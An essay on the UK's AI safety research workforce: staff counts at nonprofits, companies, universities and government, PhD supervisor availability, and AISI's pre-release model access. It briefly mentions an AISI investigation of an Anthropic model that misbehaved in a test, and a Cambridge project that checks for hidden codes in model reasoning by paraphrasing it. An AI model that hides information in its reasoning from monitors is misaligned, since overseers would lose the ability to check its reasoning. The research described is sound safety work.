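A detailed public count from September 2025 lists organisations that do technical safety research, with an estimate of the full-time staff at each. The figures below leave out groups that had closed, a duplicate entry, and Krueger's Cambridge lab, which was still listed with 15 people although he had left a year earlier.

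| Employer | Full-time researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 264 | 44% |
| Companies | 163 | 27% |
| Universities | 121 | 20% |
| Government | 51 | 9% |

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 85 of the 163 company researchers. That is consistent with the rough estimate in a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. AISI accounts for 50 of the 51 people in government. It reported more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, so the government's share has probably grown.

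Without Krueger's lab, the count includes nobody at a British university, although Yarin Gal and others work on safety at Oxford. It covers organisations known for safety work and misses academics who do such work in ordinary departments. It is also low for some groups it includes. It has ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member of the centre estimated about 18. Its figure of 30 for Google DeepMind matches the number of authors on the company's 2025 safety plan and is probably low too, since few companies would put their whole safety staff on one paper.

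Conference papers suggest that the missing group is large. An automated classification of titles and abstracts found that three leading machine learning conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. Only about 600 had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder known for safety. Many of the others probably came from university departments, which produce most AI papers. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that nonprofits employ more dedicated safety researchers than frontier developers do, but it gives little reason to think universities are unimportant.

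### Who in the UK can take an alignment student

PhD applicants need a supervisor who has a place for them. In November 2025, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a list from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had 58 names. Six were listed at UK universities: Gal, Philip Torr, Michael Osborne and Alessandro Abate at Oxford, Ilija Bogunovic at University College London (UCL), and Krueger at Cambridge. Krueger had left Cambridge 14 months earlier, which leaves five, and the list doesn't show which of them had places.

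Advertisements are better evidence of places, though they are easy to miss. According to AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, Osborne and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, offered a funded studentship at Oxford from October 2026. They offered it jointly with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, so the student may work partly on policy. TSG Lab, another Oxford group, also accepts doctoral students. At Oxford Brookes, a separate university, Cuzzolin's *PhD studentship* (2025) advertised a place on "intrinsically-aligned" machine learning from January 2026. Cambridge's Department of Engineering advertised its place in language model safety until the end of July 2026 without naming the supervisor.

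| University | Supervisor or group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Michael Osborne | On the 80,000 Hours list; studentship from October 2026 |
| Oxford | TSG Lab | Accepting doctoral students in 2026 |
| Oxford Brookes | Fabio Cuzzolin | Advertised a studentship from January 2026 |
| Cambridge | Not named | Advertised a studentship until July 2026 |
| Oxford | Yarin Gal, Philip Torr, Alessandro Abate | On the 80,000 Hours list |
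| UCL | Ilija Bogunovic | On the 80,000 Hours list; led a project for doctoral applicants, probably for 2024–25 |

By this count, four UK supervisors or groups had a recent opening in or near alignment, and four more academics might take a student. UCL's *Project Shield* shows that Bogunovic has recruited in the subject before, though not that he is doing so now. The true number is probably higher than eight, because many supervisors never advertise. One resignation still matters in a pool this small, and Krueger would have been the ninth if he had stayed and kept taking students.

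Under the broader definition of technical safety research, the UK has doctoral centres dedicated to the subject. The University of York runs one that it calls the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. It pays students with home fee status a tax-free £31,000 in 2026–27, compared with £19,237 at Oxford Brookes. That is not far below the lowest taxable salary Cambridge offered a machine learning research assistant in May. York's programme prepares people for fields such as transport and healthcare, so most of its students probably won't do alignment research.

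Safe and Trusted AI, a centre shared by King's College London and Imperial, also covers a wide range of topics. One student studies how language models work internally, another uses formal logic to stop a program from taking unsafe actions, and a third builds models that predict crime in London. Centres like these reduce the effect of losing one supervisor, because they have funding and staff beyond a single lab. They help less when an applicant wants to study deception in language models and the only suitable supervisor has no room for another student.

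### Universities as teachers and critics

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders believe the departures do serious damage. In an essay on Schneier on Security, they argue that universities do research out of curiosity and examine companies' work independently, and that losing people to industry threatens both roles. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* also questions whether academia can keep enough talent to counterbalance company laboratories.

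*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the argument to safety. It reports that industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and argues that there are already signs of an effect on what safety researchers choose to investigate. If the people best able to test a chatbot all work for the company that sells it, they may study the problems the company wants to solve and neglect others, even if nobody suppresses a finding.

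The evidence on teaching supports this position. Gofman and Jin found that losing AI professors hurt later students most, and Cambridge's alignment places shrank when Krueger resigned. The evidence on criticism is more mixed, because some of the harshest public criticism of AI companies now comes from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's main warning and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

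Hubinger's statement shows that an employee can criticise the whole industry, including his own employer, but not that he could publish every test his employer would prefer to keep private. In the same post he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, a judgement outsiders cannot check. An academic who runs an experiment on a public model can publish the method and let anyone repeat it.

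Krueger's career shows that teaching and public criticism are separate roles. Montreal lost a teacher for the year when he went on leave to run Evitable and became a full-time public critic of AI companies. A university post had given him students and credibility with other researchers, but he evidently didn't think he had to be teaching to challenge the companies.

Schneier and Sanders also argue that strong institutions matter more than star researchers, because teams do the most important science. This is hard to reconcile with alarm about individual departures, since a department as robust as they would like should survive losing one lecturer. Cambridge coped with Krueger's departure for at least two of his existing students, but not for later applicants.

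Schneier and Sanders propose that universities offer intellectual freedom and fairer pay for junior staff, without trying to match company salaries. They cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than jobs that forbid it. If freedom to publish is worth 20 per cent, someone with a £100,000 offer from a company that bans publication might accept £80,000 elsewhere. But a new assistant professor at Cambridge can earn just under £60,000, so job security and other benefits would have to make up the rest. One reader of the essay, who had moved from an elite American university to a large industrial laboratory, replied that teamwork had been better in industry and that the most innovative work often happens there. Some people may therefore leave universities for the same things Schneier and Sanders want universities to offer.

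### Circulation between universities and companies

A more relaxed view is that people, money and ideas move both ways between universities and companies, so a researcher who takes a company job is not necessarily lost to academia. BCG describes leading research as spanning university and corporate laboratories, and gives the example of Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic and is still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins. BCG advises large companies, so it has some interest in presenting these moves as healthy, but Cambridge has its own examples. Neil Lawrence came back from Amazon, Carl Rasmussen takes students while he works for Secondmind, and Ghahramani won £2.6 million for a Cambridge project while working for Google.

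Joint papers also give this view some support. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers accepted at the three conferences, but the company led only 42 of them. Its staff often work on projects led by other organisations, so an academic may gain a co-author with experience of larger models.

But circulation helps doctoral students only if someone involved takes them on. Ghahramani's dual post brought Cambridge money and research but no new doctoral places, and Kaplan's leave suggests the same pattern in America. At most 30 per cent of the American researchers who went into industry had come back within five years. A researcher who returns after five years has circulated, but has also missed five intakes of doctoral students. At Krueger's rate, that means eight or nine students, who can't wait for the supervisor to come back.

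The argument that a London job still serves the UK also depends on what Google keeps in London. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California within the previous year, took over. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, wrote that Google was moving its AI leadership out of London and concentrating it in California. Oversight of Gemini, Google's main family of models, had moved with Kavukcuoglu.

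Accounts of the change differ. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he preferred science to running a technology company. Constantin also describes a version with more conflict, which begins with Hassabis demanding and winning more control after an image generator failed in 2024. For UK universities, the reason matters less than the fact that the person in charge of the laboratory now works in California.

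None of this shows that Google has moved its London researchers. Hassabis remains chair of DeepMind and is now Alphabet's chief scientist. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, as saying the new role would let Hassabis focus on shaping the future of AGI. Albergotti lists preventing catastrophic harm from AI among Hassabis's main interests, so Hassabis may have more time for safety, though he has less control over what the laboratory builds.

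Any harm to the UK would come more slowly and be harder to measure. Executives in California will decide how many safety researchers to employ in London and whether to keep paying for posts and scholarships at British universities. They may well continue to do both, since London has many of the people they want to hire. Albergotti also expected the change to lead to more departures from Google, which had already lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Some of those who leave could return to British universities, but those in the recent examples went to competitors or start-ups.

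### Safety work at developers and in government

Some people think that safety research does the most good close to the strongest models, or inside a government that can act on it. On this view, a university that sends its graduates to Google DeepMind or AISI has succeeded. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind, he believed that safety research did the most good at companies, but he has since called that belief a mistake. He still argues for working in government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. A new lecturer would rarely have such direct influence on what companies promise. He also tells people early in their careers that few places offer a better mix of public service, advanced safety research and good mentors.

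Alexandra Souly's career fits this argument well. She studied maths at Cambridge and machine learning at UCL, and now works on AISI's red team, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. She also mentors newcomers in London through MATS. In October 2026 she and five colleagues wrote *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of an Anthropic model. AISI published it after the model misbehaved in one of its own tests. Two British universities helped to train her, and the public got an independent assessment of a company's product. Her move seems a loss only to a department that might have hired her.

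However, AISI's work depends on access that others control, and it lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, so the problem at that point was limited to one Anthropic model.

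On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two smaller GPT-6 models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that both companies are American. A British institute can do little about such a decision, however good its researchers are.

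Access had returned by early October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before their release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google was not one of the two companies in the White House request, so his example doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic have resumed sharing on the old terms. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

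The episode weakens the claim that AISI can replace academic research, but it doesn't show that universities would have done better. A Cambridge lecturer would not normally get early access to Mythos 5.1 either. AISI lost access to some models for about a month, but it still had its staff, its earlier results and the models already on sale.

Universities have a different kind of security, because some of their research needs nobody's permission. Schneier and Sanders point to Apertus, a language model built by Swiss universities with open code, training data and parameters. No company or government can easily withdraw a model that researchers have already copied. However, Apertus is much less capable than the newest commercial models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger systems.

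The studentship in language model safety at Cambridge includes research that can be done without early access. In one of its two opening projects, according to C2D3, the student would paraphrase a model's written reasoning and check whether its final answer gets worse. Suppose a model solves a logic puzzle but fails when its reasoning is paraphrased with every step intact. The model must have relied on something in the original wording beyond its plain meaning, perhaps a hidden code. The student can run this test on any model that allows changes to its reasoning, including an open one, and has several years to find out why a paraphrase makes it fail.

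AISI and the companies also need people who already know how to do such research. Short programmes can supply some of them. Souly and her colleagues offer their MATS trainees one or two hours of individual supervision a week. That may be as much as many doctoral students get, but it lasts for months instead of years. Longer training still comes mainly from universities. Mrinank Sharma, for example, did a doctorate at Oxford before he led a safety team at Anthropic. If UK universities lost most of their alignment supervisors, AISI could recruit from abroad for a while, but it would have to compete with the American companies for the same people.

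Graduates can go to AISI or to developers without causing that shortage. A lab the size of Krueger's would train about 52 people in thirty years. If 51 of them left academia and one became an alignment supervisor at a British university, the number of supervisors would stay the same, provided the original lab kept running until then.
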